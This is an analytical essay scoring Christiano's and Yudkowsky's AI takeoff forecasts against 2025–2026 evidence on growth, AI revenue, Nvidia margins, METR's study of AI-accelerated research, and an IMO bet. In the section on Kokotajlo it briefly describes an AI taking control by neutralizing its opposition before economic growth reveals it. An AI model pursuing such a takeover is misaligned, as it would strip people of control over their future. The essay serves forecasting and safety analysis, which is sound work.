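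Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse to allow this, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, later gave another reason for doubt. For the test to succeed, AI must be capable enough to double the economy but not capable enough to bring about superintelligence within the same four years. Developers must also choose to build such a system, businesses must find uses for it, and governments must let them. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky would put the chance of all this far below 30%, and Yudkowsky agreed.

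This is one of the few forecasts for which both sides gave something like a probability. If Christiano's probability of a slow takeoff is his original 70% and Yudkowsky's is 10% (a guess at "far below 30%"), Christiano's credit would be 0.70 ÷ 0.10, or 7, after a slow takeoff and 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or a third, after a fast one.

Yudkowsky could win a bet on this forecast only at the very end. Christiano would win as soon as a four-year doubling was complete, but Yudkowsky expects years of ordinary growth and, up to a point, so does Christiano. When Christiano suggested betting on 10% world growth in a year, he said that Yudkowsky would not "get to win until doom". Yudkowsky wanted to exclude years in which the economy was merely recovering from a pandemic. He also said that his view did not forbid 10% growth from AI, though such growth would sound much more like Christiano's view.

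Christiano later offered another version, though neither version became a bet. He gave more than a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10%, caused by automation, before 2045. Four years at 10% would raise output by 46%, well short of a doubling.

### Kokotajlo's case against output as a measure

In a separate essay, Kokotajlo argued that anyone concerned with safety should watch for the point of no return rather than world output. After that point, people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and it could easily come before growth speeds up. An AI only has to neutralize its opposition to take control, whereas raising world output requires companies to deploy AI across much of the economy, which may take years.

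His historical example was European colonization. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Anyone relying on output to detect the new balance of power would have noticed it more than a century late.

One reader added that an important new technology can reduce growth at first. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt describe how steam engines and electric dynamos required costly reorganization before they brought economic gains.

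Kokotajlo preferred to ask whether minor disasters would give warning, how many groups would have comparable AI, and how well people would understand the risk. They are closer to what safety researchers care about, but two people could easily disagree about the answers, whereas statisticians measure economic output every year. Christiano was not persuaded. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expected AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy them and speed up growth in the months or years before much better versions appeared.

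Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff, by Christiano's definition, at about 85%, and later wrote that recent progress was making one look more and more likely. He expected superintelligence within a few years and thought world output would then double in a year or less. That would leave weaker AI very little time to spread through the economy and double output first.

By this argument, rapid progress is evidence against Christiano's forecast, even if the progress is smooth. Todd's review found that nearly everyone had underestimated recent progress, so Christiano's original 70% is probably too high now.

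### World growth in 2025 and 2026

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). If the 2027 forecast is right, world output would have to grow by about 25% a year from 2028 through 2030 to double over the four years ending in 2030.

These totals understate AI's effect, because spending on AI helped offset the damage from a war in the Middle East that had pushed oil above $100 a barrel. The benefits were concentrated in countries that build AI systems or supply the hardware, such as South Korea and Malaysia. By October 2026 only 32 countries accounted for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. The United States, home of most of the leading laboratories, was on course for 2.3% growth, partly because it imports much of the equipment.

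Most of this effect comes from building AI rather than using it. A new data center adds to output during construction, as any construction project does. Christiano's forecast requires AI to produce goods and services itself, or to make workers much more productive. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) quotes the IMF as saying that whether AI will deliver faster productivity growth "remains to be seen".

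*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager on whether US output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. At those odds, MacAskill's side should expect to profit if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

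The bettors also addressed Yudkowsky's worry about recoveries by measuring growth from the previous peak. But a win for MacAskill would not necessarily settle Christiano's forecast, because the bet covers only one country and a single year of 15% growth is much less than a doubling.

### AI revenue and investment

Christiano's forecasts about the AI industry are easier to check. In the 2021 exchange, he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected investment to reach the trillions, mostly in the hope of future profits, and thought revenue would probably reach the trillions too. He thought AI could fairly easily reach a few hundred billion dollars in annual revenue just by absorbing money that technology companies already spent on research.

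Yudkowsky said the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his view, but he looked for something earlier to bet on. When Christiano asked what the world might look like in ten years without a superintelligence, Yudkowsky listed self-driving cars, a much better coding assistant, and AI companions that were both a moral panic and "a hundred-billion-dollar industry".

By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion and OpenAI's was over $40 billion, according to *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Annualized revenue extends the current rate of sales over a full year, so it exceeds what a growing company has earned. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion, a combined rate of about $73 billion a year.

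The industry therefore reached roughly the size Yudkowsky had allowed for, in half the time, though mainly by selling general assistants and coding tools rather than companions. Even the annualized figure of $105 billion is still less than a thousandth of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. If it tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in about two years and equal today's world output in about six and a half. As Yudkowsky pointed out, the value people get from AI may be much larger than what they pay, because competition holds prices down.

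Investment is well ahead of revenue. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data center products in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That is about $430 billion a year, or four times the annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. At that rate, customers would spend $1 trillion on these products in two years and four months, not counting buildings and power.

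Christiano had also expected AI companies to bid up the prices of what they need. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, with the latest increase mainly for memory chips. The IMF reported that demand for AI was adding to inflation.

AI investment grew in a way closer to Christiano's account than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had said that it would grow rapidly mainly if someone found a way to make huge profits that regulators did not block. Regulators have largely left software alone, which fits his account, but investors have spent far more than the leading laboratories earn. They seem to be betting on future profits, and the IMF's chief economist listed a "reassessment of AI profitability" among the risks to growth.

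The growth was also fairly continuous. Christiano said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if total AI research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Nvidia's revenue, only a rough guide to research spending, grew by 62% in the year to October 2025 and 103% in the next, which is very fast but far short of a tenfold jump.

None of this earns Christiano much credit yet, because revenue and investment have only recently, if at all, left the range Yudkowsky said he could accept. The trillions would be a better test, but Yudkowsky softened his position on them before the exchange ended. He wrote that there could be "a trillion bucks in what looks like AI R&D" while the fatal system came from an odd prototype off to one side, just as the Wright brothers built their airplane far from the main investment in transport. Later that day he added that he could also imagine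 a dangerous AI coming from the center of a gold rush, though he said this sounded less like the history of technology he knew.

### The Codex calculation

Christiano's most precise forecasts were about Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI has since reused the name for a newer product. He thought Codex was not yet useful and expected a series of coding assistants, each slightly less bad than the last, that would eventually speed up programming a great deal. For revenue, he suggested "something like" a quick rise to less than $10 million a year, then a doubling every year.

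If revenue started at the full $10 million in 2021, five doublings would take it to $320 million in 2026. Companies actually spent $34 billion on AI coding tools that year (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*), about a hundred times as much. Growing from $10 million to $34 billion in five years takes nearly twelve doublings, or about fivefold growth every year.

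Anthropic's Claude Code accounts for much of the difference. According to Ghaffary's *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut*, it began as a side project of one employee, Boris Cherny, and Anthropic released it publicly in February 2025. The figures below for 2025 and February 2026 are from Ghaffary, and those for March to June are from 虎嗅网. The August figure is an estimate by the data firm TickerTrends, reported in 凤凰网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026).

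| Date | Claude Code's annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| Within six months of release | $1 billion |
| February 2026 | $2.5 billion |
| End of March 2026 | Over $6 billion |
| End of April 2026 | Over $10 billion |
| June 2026 | Over $14 billion |
| August 10, 2026 | $15.1 billion |

Claude Code is a single product, like the one Christiano was discussing, and by August its revenue was 47 times his figure. In fairness, he offered that figure as a rough illustration in a chat. He had even mentioned a reason to expect slow growth, that a coding tool has to win over large numbers of programmers.

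Claude Code's revenue also grew unevenly, rising more than fivefold between February and June but only about 6% between July 6 and August 10. In 2021 Yudkowsky suggested a bet that Christiano would win if Codex's income followed a smooth exponential, growing by the same factor in equal periods, and Yudkowsky would win if it looked "jumpier". They never worked out how to measure this.

Competition caused part of that slowdown. TickerTrends estimated that Claude Code grew 5.2% over the four weeks to August 10, while OpenAI's new Codex grew 20.8%. Codex soon passed 20 million weekly users. The whole market may have grown more steadily than any one product, so total spending over time would be a fairer test than Claude Code alone.

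Christiano also wrote that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had been nearly as profitable in recent years. Rojas describes a market for coding tools that grew from almost nothing to $34 billion in two years. That figure is sales rather than profits, but it is hard to reconcile with Christiano's forecast.

Christiano was right about the order of events. Programmers already used the coding assistants Cursor and Microsoft's Copilot before Claude Code took over more of the work. He cared most about whether a project could produce far more value than its research had cost, which he said would surprise him. Claude Code wasn't such a case, because Cherny's side project relied on models that Anthropic had spent heavily to build. Christiano had also argued that if an AI could end the world without warning, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear without warning.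 Claude Code has come closer to that than any earlier AI product, but it had useful predecessors and is still well short of $100 billion a year.

Yudkowsky deserves a little credit. He said in 2021 that if he had to bet on some product's income jumping sharply, he would choose one in a lightly regulated industry, "like Codex or anime waifus". But he also said he would have no right to be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years. Suppose, as a guess, that his view gave a 15% chance that coding tools would earn over $10 billion a year by 2026, and Christiano's gave 5%. Christiano would then get a third as much credit as Yudkowsky (0.05 ÷ 0.15).

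### Nvidia's markup

Nvidia designs most of the graphics processors (GPUs) that companies use to train and run AI. In 2021 Christiano believed the company was selling them for ten times what they cost to make. He expected competitors to reduce this markup over the coming years, making computing cheaper, and customers eventually to move away from GPUs. He thought Google had caught up very quickly with its own AI chips. He also predicted that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies that benefit from AI. But the same idea had failed the year before, when Nvidia rose 70% and his other semiconductor shares rose 50%.

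The closest public measure is *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of the products. A company with a gross margin of m sells its products for 1 ÷ (1 − m) times their direct cost. The 2024 and 2025 figures below are from NVIDIA (2025), and the 2026 figures are from Tom's Hardware.

| Quarter ending in October | Revenue | Gross margin | Price ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
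| 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% | 3.9 |
| 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% | 3.8 |
| 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | 4.0 |

A tenfold markup means a gross margin of 90%, so Christiano's starting figure was either too high or referred only to the cost of making certain chips. But his forecast concerned the direction of change, and the markup has held steady while revenue more than tripled. Nvidia's net income in the 2026 quarter was $65.3 billion, more than its total revenue a year earlier.

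There are some weak signs of the competition he expected. Nvidia's sales to the biggest cloud companies, the customers best able to design their own chips, grew by 71% in a year, while its sales to other data center customers grew by 195%. But Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to run its models on Nvidia's hardware for the first time.

Christiano forecast that Nvidia's customers would "eventually" leave. When Yudkowsky asked whether he expected GPU prices to fall within a couple of years, Christiano answered that he expected computing to get cheaper over "the coming years" as the markup shrank. Five years later the markup had not shrunk, so the forecast has failed on any reasonable reading of "the coming years", though Nvidia's customers could still leave.

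Yudkowsky made no forecast about Nvidia, so he cannot claim credit for the failure of Christiano's. But he did say that Nvidia's lead sounded unlike the world Christiano described. This matters for takeoff because Christiano's argument relies on competitors catching up wherever there is a lot of money to be made. Few leads in business have been worth more than Nvidia's, and its competitors have not yet forced it to cut its margin.

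### Where the economic forecasts stand

| Christiano's forecast | Result by late 2026 | Yudkowsky's position |
|---|---|---|
| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Untested | Thought it very unlikely |
| Revenue and investment grow into the trillions | Growing quickly, but annual totals not clearly there yet | First "pretty darn prohibited", then possible |
| Coding assistants become useful by stages | Confirmed | Allowed it |
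| Codex revenue starts below $10 million and doubles yearly | Too low by a factor of about 100 for coding tools | Allowed it, but also allowed a big jump |
| Nvidia's markup erodes | Wrong so far | No forecast |

Christiano deserves little credit for his confirmed forecast about coding assistants, because Yudkowsky's view also allowed for it. His failed forecasts on Codex and Nvidia hurt his own record more than they hurt him in the comparison with Yudkowsky, who either spread his predictions across several outcomes or made none.

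As the error on Codex shows, weaker AI became valuable sooner than Christiano expected, which fits his claim that it would matter before takeoff. But if AI's abilities are advancing as fast as that revenue suggests, less time may remain for the rest of the economy to double.

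## Christiano's forecast that AI would speed up AI research by degrees

How quickly AI can improve AI partly determines how much time the economy has to double before takeoff. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones. They disagreed about how long its early, weak form would last. By late 2026 the leading laboratories were using AI heavily in their own research, so there is now some evidence on that question.

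### A doubling, then a faster one

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) predicted that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that is great at it. In the 2021 exchange, he added that he expected AI in any given field to become steadily more useful until its output was comparable to that of humans. From that point, AI's impact would take about a year to double, not weeks. Total output would start to grow noticeably faster around the same time, because the fast-growing part would no longer be small.

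Christiano described a milestone at which AI makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he explains that this means the whole field moves twice as fast, after allowing for all practical bottlenecks. The next doubling in research speed might take another six months, and the one after that three months.

If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months. So even on Christiano's gradual view, AI research could go from double its old speed to unlimited speed within a year. He gave these intervals loosely and did not say how long the halving would continue.

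Yudkowsky asked what would happen if human gatekeepers held up the research indefinitely. Christiano answered that the milestone would then never arrive and he would have been wrong. As an exception to his forecast, he thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. A long voluntary pause on such use could make the eventual takeoff more sudden.

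Christiano and Yudkowsky did not agree on how to measure AI progress. Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph of it. Christiano suggested tracking how fast the amount of computing needed for a given task falls, or how much output improves when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky thought the fall in computing would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

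### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's main objection was that "before" could mean five years before or five days before. Over the last 10,000 years, he wrote, humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, and 10,000 years is very short in evolutionary time. By analogy, AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might arrive a month, or possibly an hour, before AI that is great at it, and he thought it made little difference which.

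Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. He pointed out that a nuclear pile behaves very differently when k is 0.999 than when it is 1.001.

To apply this to AI, suppose that each improvement leads to k further improvements, each of which leads to k more. The total from one original improvement is:

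1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

This comes to 10 when k is 0.9 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A small change in an AI's design could therefore make a very large difference to the result.

But the difference takes a long time to appear. After 100 cycles, the total is about 95 if k is 0.999 and about 105 if k is 1.001. Someone watching could easily miss that one process will die out and the other will grow forever. At 1.001, it takes about 1,000 cycles for each round of improvements to become e times as large as it was at the start (e is about 2.7). How long that takes depends on the length of a cycle:

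| k | Cycles to grow by a factor of e | With one-day cycles | With three-month cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 1,000 | 2.7 years | 250 years |
| 1.01 | 100 | 100 days | 25 years |
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 days | 2.6 years |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 days | 7 months |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 days | 4 months |

Real reactors show why the slow steps matter. Fewer than 1% of the neutrons come out late, typically by several seconds. As long as the reaction needs these late neutrons to keep going, its power rises over seconds or minutes, slowly enough for operators to control. Once k is high enough for the other neutrons to sustain the reaction alone, power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

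AI research has slow steps too. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that Google's computing capacity in 2026 depends on decisions he made in 2024. As long as AI progress needs new chips, a full cycle of improvement could take about two years, but if better algorithms were enough, it might take weeks or days.

The same formula can describe the stage before k reaches 1. Suppose human researchers keep making improvements at a steady rate, and each improvement quickly leads to k more with AI's help. AI then multiplies the pace of progress by 1 ÷ (1 − k), so progress is twice as fast when k is 0.5. If k rises by 0.5 a year, it reaches 0.75 six months later, and progress is four times as fast. Three months after that, k is 0.875 and progress is eight times as fast.

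These are exactly Christiano's intervals. Yudkowsky's month fits the same formula if k climbs from 0.5 to 1 twelve times as quickly, so the two men disagree about how fast k rises. Yudkowsky expected a sudden rise because he thought a small change in design could produce a much more general mind.

### The evidence from Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

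METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3. This estimate relied mainly on the 1.9-fold increase on Anthropic's capabilities index. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

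METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. That is just short of Christiano's milestone, and it applies to one company, while he was talking about the whole field.

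The AI systems mostly worked as assistants. They could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

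Most experts had not expected this result. METR explains, in a text translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that a clear acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing. Zvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of METR's evidence. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. METR's staff disagreed among themselves about how to interpret what they saw. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid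 Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In May, METR (2026) criticized the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. Christiano had described this intermediate stage eight years earlier.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section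 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the models of July 2026 had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's evidence that research had already doubled in speed.

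### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

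Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warned that changes in these choices may explain part of the improvement. Researchers might have handed over easier tasks as they learned what the agents were good at, or harder ones as they came to trust them. It is also hard to tell from the rates where new ideas come from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, some of the people who worked on the early stage of training had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

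By October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. But the models' overall progress had not sped up nearly as much. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that leading models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Some of the agents' work may show up only in later models.

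In an October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up of AI research as a whole, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). DeepMind based this conclusion on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work. The company's internal index, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, about 30% faster than the previous 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing.

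| Company | Recent period | New pace ÷ earlier pace | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since October 2025 | 1.9 | Most informative evidence redacted |
| OpenAI | Since August 2025 | 1.2 | Earlier pace is Epoch AI's figure for the field |
| Google DeepMind | Since April 2026 | 1.3 | Could be chance |

Google's leaders have described the same research differently. Sergey Brin, a co-founder, said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Later that month, Pichai said it was "pretty far from the end state of RSI", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement with speeding up the development of its models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind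 chief* (2026).

These statements contradict each other less than they seem to, because Pichai was talking about AI that improves itself without people, while Brin described researchers and models working "hand in hand". Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with the October report, unless AI's contribution grew quickly in the following weeks or the report's survey and index did not capture it.

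Together, the figures suggest that the field as a whole has not reached Christiano's doubling, though Anthropic may have. All three companies' point estimates are above 1.

### How fast the loop could run

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that automated AI research would compress many years of progress into months. That prediction depends heavily on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

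Christiano's intervals of six and three months assume that it is no harder. If research moves twice as fast and the next doubling takes the same amount of work, it takes half as long. Suppose instead that each doubling of research speed takes d times as much work as the previous one. Each interval is then d ÷ 2 times as long as the one before:

| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling (d) | Successive intervals, in months | Time until speed is unlimited |
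|---|---|---|
| The same | 6, 3, 1.5 | 12 months |
| 1.4 times | 6, 4.2, 2.9 | 20 months |
| 2 times | 6, 6, 6 | Never, though growth stays exponential |
| 3 times | 6, 9, 13.5 | Never, and growth slows down |

This simple model also has a threshold, at d = 2. If d were just below 2, research would accelerate for years before anything dramatic happened. No company has published enough data to estimate d for AI research, and METR's estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic are redacted.

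Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up research. Thomas Kwa of METR modeled what Anthropic's growing output of code implies about its researchers' productivity. One commenter on his post considered researchers who spend half their time on work other than coding. If they need both kinds of work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double their output. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' work, and sees computing as another possible constraint, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

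A bottleneck could explain why Anthropic's staff might feel 12 times as productive while the company's progress only doubled. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, overall progress doubles. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same amount, progress is 5.7 times as fast, and if it speeds up all of the work, progress is 12 times as fast. Most of the gain would therefore come from speeding up the last 10% of the work.

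Christiano argued in 2018 that there would be no jump of this kind. He expected that by the time people dropped out of a process completely, they would be adding only modestly to its output. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly described how cars replaced horses or how people stopped mattering at Go.

METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Most researchers the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed in 2026 expected recursive self-improvement within three to twelve months.

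### Whether these systems are what Yudkowsky meant

The case for giving Christiano credit rests on his prediction of a stage in which AI would be useful but unimpressive at AI research. Yudkowsky replied that such a stage might last a month or an hour. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents could already finish almost a quarter of their shorter research tasks. Nine months later they were much better, but people still directed the research and supplied most of the ideas. The stage is not over and has already lasted much longer than a month.

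Christiano's forecast also predicted the mechanism of takeoff, which makes it more relevant than a smooth trend in test scores. Nobody could have made it in 2018 by extending a trend, because AI was then doing very little AI research.

Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that he was talking about an AI that understands and rewrites itself, not an assistant to human researchers. In the 2021 exchange he imagined a narrow program that helps design Google's AI chips, letting researchers finish a two-month paper in one month. He asked whether this would fulfill Christiano's prophecy, and assumed it would not. He also sketched a possible foom that started with an AI "tentatively helping to build smaller AIs" inside DeepMind. He didn't say how long that stage would last, so it might have lasted years.

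The nuclear comparison also allows for a long early stage. Yudkowsky noted that physicists built and experimented with nuclear systems before they had one that could sustain a chain reaction. A k that stayed well below 1 for years would not contradict him if the last part of its rise was quick.

But he also said those early nuclear systems produced little net power, whereas today's research agents are already very valuable to their users. In one OpenAI survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. In another, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. This looks more like Christiano's picture, in which intermediate systems matter.

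The dispute depends on what "mediocre" means, which neither of them defined. If the word covers any AI that helps with AI research, Yudkowsky's figure of a month was badly wrong, but Christiano's forecast was also easy to satisfy. If it covers only an AI that can improve itself without people, the stage has not started and could still be very short.

How much credit Christiano gets depends on how a bystander reads Yudkowsky. The probabilities here are guesses. Suppose Christiano's view gave an 85% chance that AI would noticeably speed up AI research for at least nine months before takeoff. If Yudkowsky meant AI like today's assistants, his view might have given this a 20% chance, and Christiano's credit is the ratio 0.85 ÷ 0.20, or about 4. If Yudkowsky meant something else, his view might have given it 80%, and the ratio is only 1.06. A bystander who finds the two readings equally plausible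 would average Yudkowsky's probabilities to 50%, for a ratio of 1.7. That is useful evidence for the gradualists, and it bears more directly on takeoff than their other successes do.

The next year could be much more informative. If Anthropic's research did reach double its old speed in October 2026, then on Christiano's intervals it would reach four times the old speed around April 2027 and eight times around July. Yudkowsky's month would mean a much more sudden rise, at a date he never tried to predict. If the speed-up stays close to 2 for several years, both will have overestimated how strongly AI progress accelerates further AI progress.

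## The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad

Most of the credit ratios so far depend on guesses about what probability Christiano or Yudkowsky would have given. But both gave probabilities in advance for one question whose outcome is now known, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

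The IMO is a yearly contest for students who have not yet started university. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write full proofs for three very hard problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. About 8% of contestants win gold.

### How they found the disagreement

In the comments on their 2021 exchange, Christiano kept asking Yudkowsky for forecasts that could be checked before takeoff. Yudkowsky suggested theorem proving, which earned little money but which he thought could advance quickly if people put more effort into it. He said he would not be surprised by a run of shocking headlines in 2023 and an AI gold medal in 2024.

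Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2024 at about 1%, then 2%, and the chance of a gold by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. A reader noted that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance by 2025 at about 8%, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky found this funny and doubled the 8% to about 16%.

Christiano had attended the IMO in 2008 and based his first estimate on his memory of it. When he looked through ten recent contests, he found that solving four of the six problems had been enough for gold more often than he remembered, and that a machine might be able to solve the problems from some years. He raised his estimate to 8% within a week, without seeing any new progress in AI. He later described his first estimate as a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are.

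Christiano kept a separate 4% forecast that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. He was most confident about the hardest problems, and thought gold was a noisy test of whether an AI could solve them, because with four contests to try, an AI might get gold in an unusually easy year.

### The terms

Christiano published both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He took most of the conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest to build an AI that wins gold, but he and Yudkowsky dropped its requirement that the AI be open source. The AI had to exist before the olympiad and work within the contestants' time limits. A silver or bronze medal would not count for either man, though Christiano thought that result much more likely than gold, at perhaps 20%.

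He later added details on the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, but it would get no partial credit. A company could grade its own AI's answers if the grading looked defensible. The company could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report only the best one.

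The deadline was less clear. Yudkowsky had said the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, which might allow an attempt months after the July contest. Christiano said he would have given that version about a 10% chance.

For the second forecast, Christiano needed a rule for picking the hardest problem before anyone had seen it. He chose problem 6, the last one on the second day. He would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging things).

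Readers disagreed about whether 4% and 8% were in the right proportion. One thought the rule for choosing the hardest problem could easily pick one that is hard for people but routine for software, and would have given solving it a higher probability than winning gold. Another, who had won an IMO silver medal and served on the jury of a similar contest in Romania, thought gold was much easier. In the 2015 contest, for example, this reader thought specialized software might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving problem 6, a combinatorics problem.

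### What each side stood to gain

The credit formula gives a different ratio for each outcome:

AI wins gold: 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2, in Yudkowsky's favor

AI does not win gold: 0.92 ÷ 0.84 = 1.1, in Christiano's favor

Christiano expressed these ratios in *bits*, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if he won, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if he won. A bystander who started at even odds would move to 67% for Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky won, but only to 52% for Christiano if Christiano won. Christiano would need about eight wins of this size to make up for one loss.

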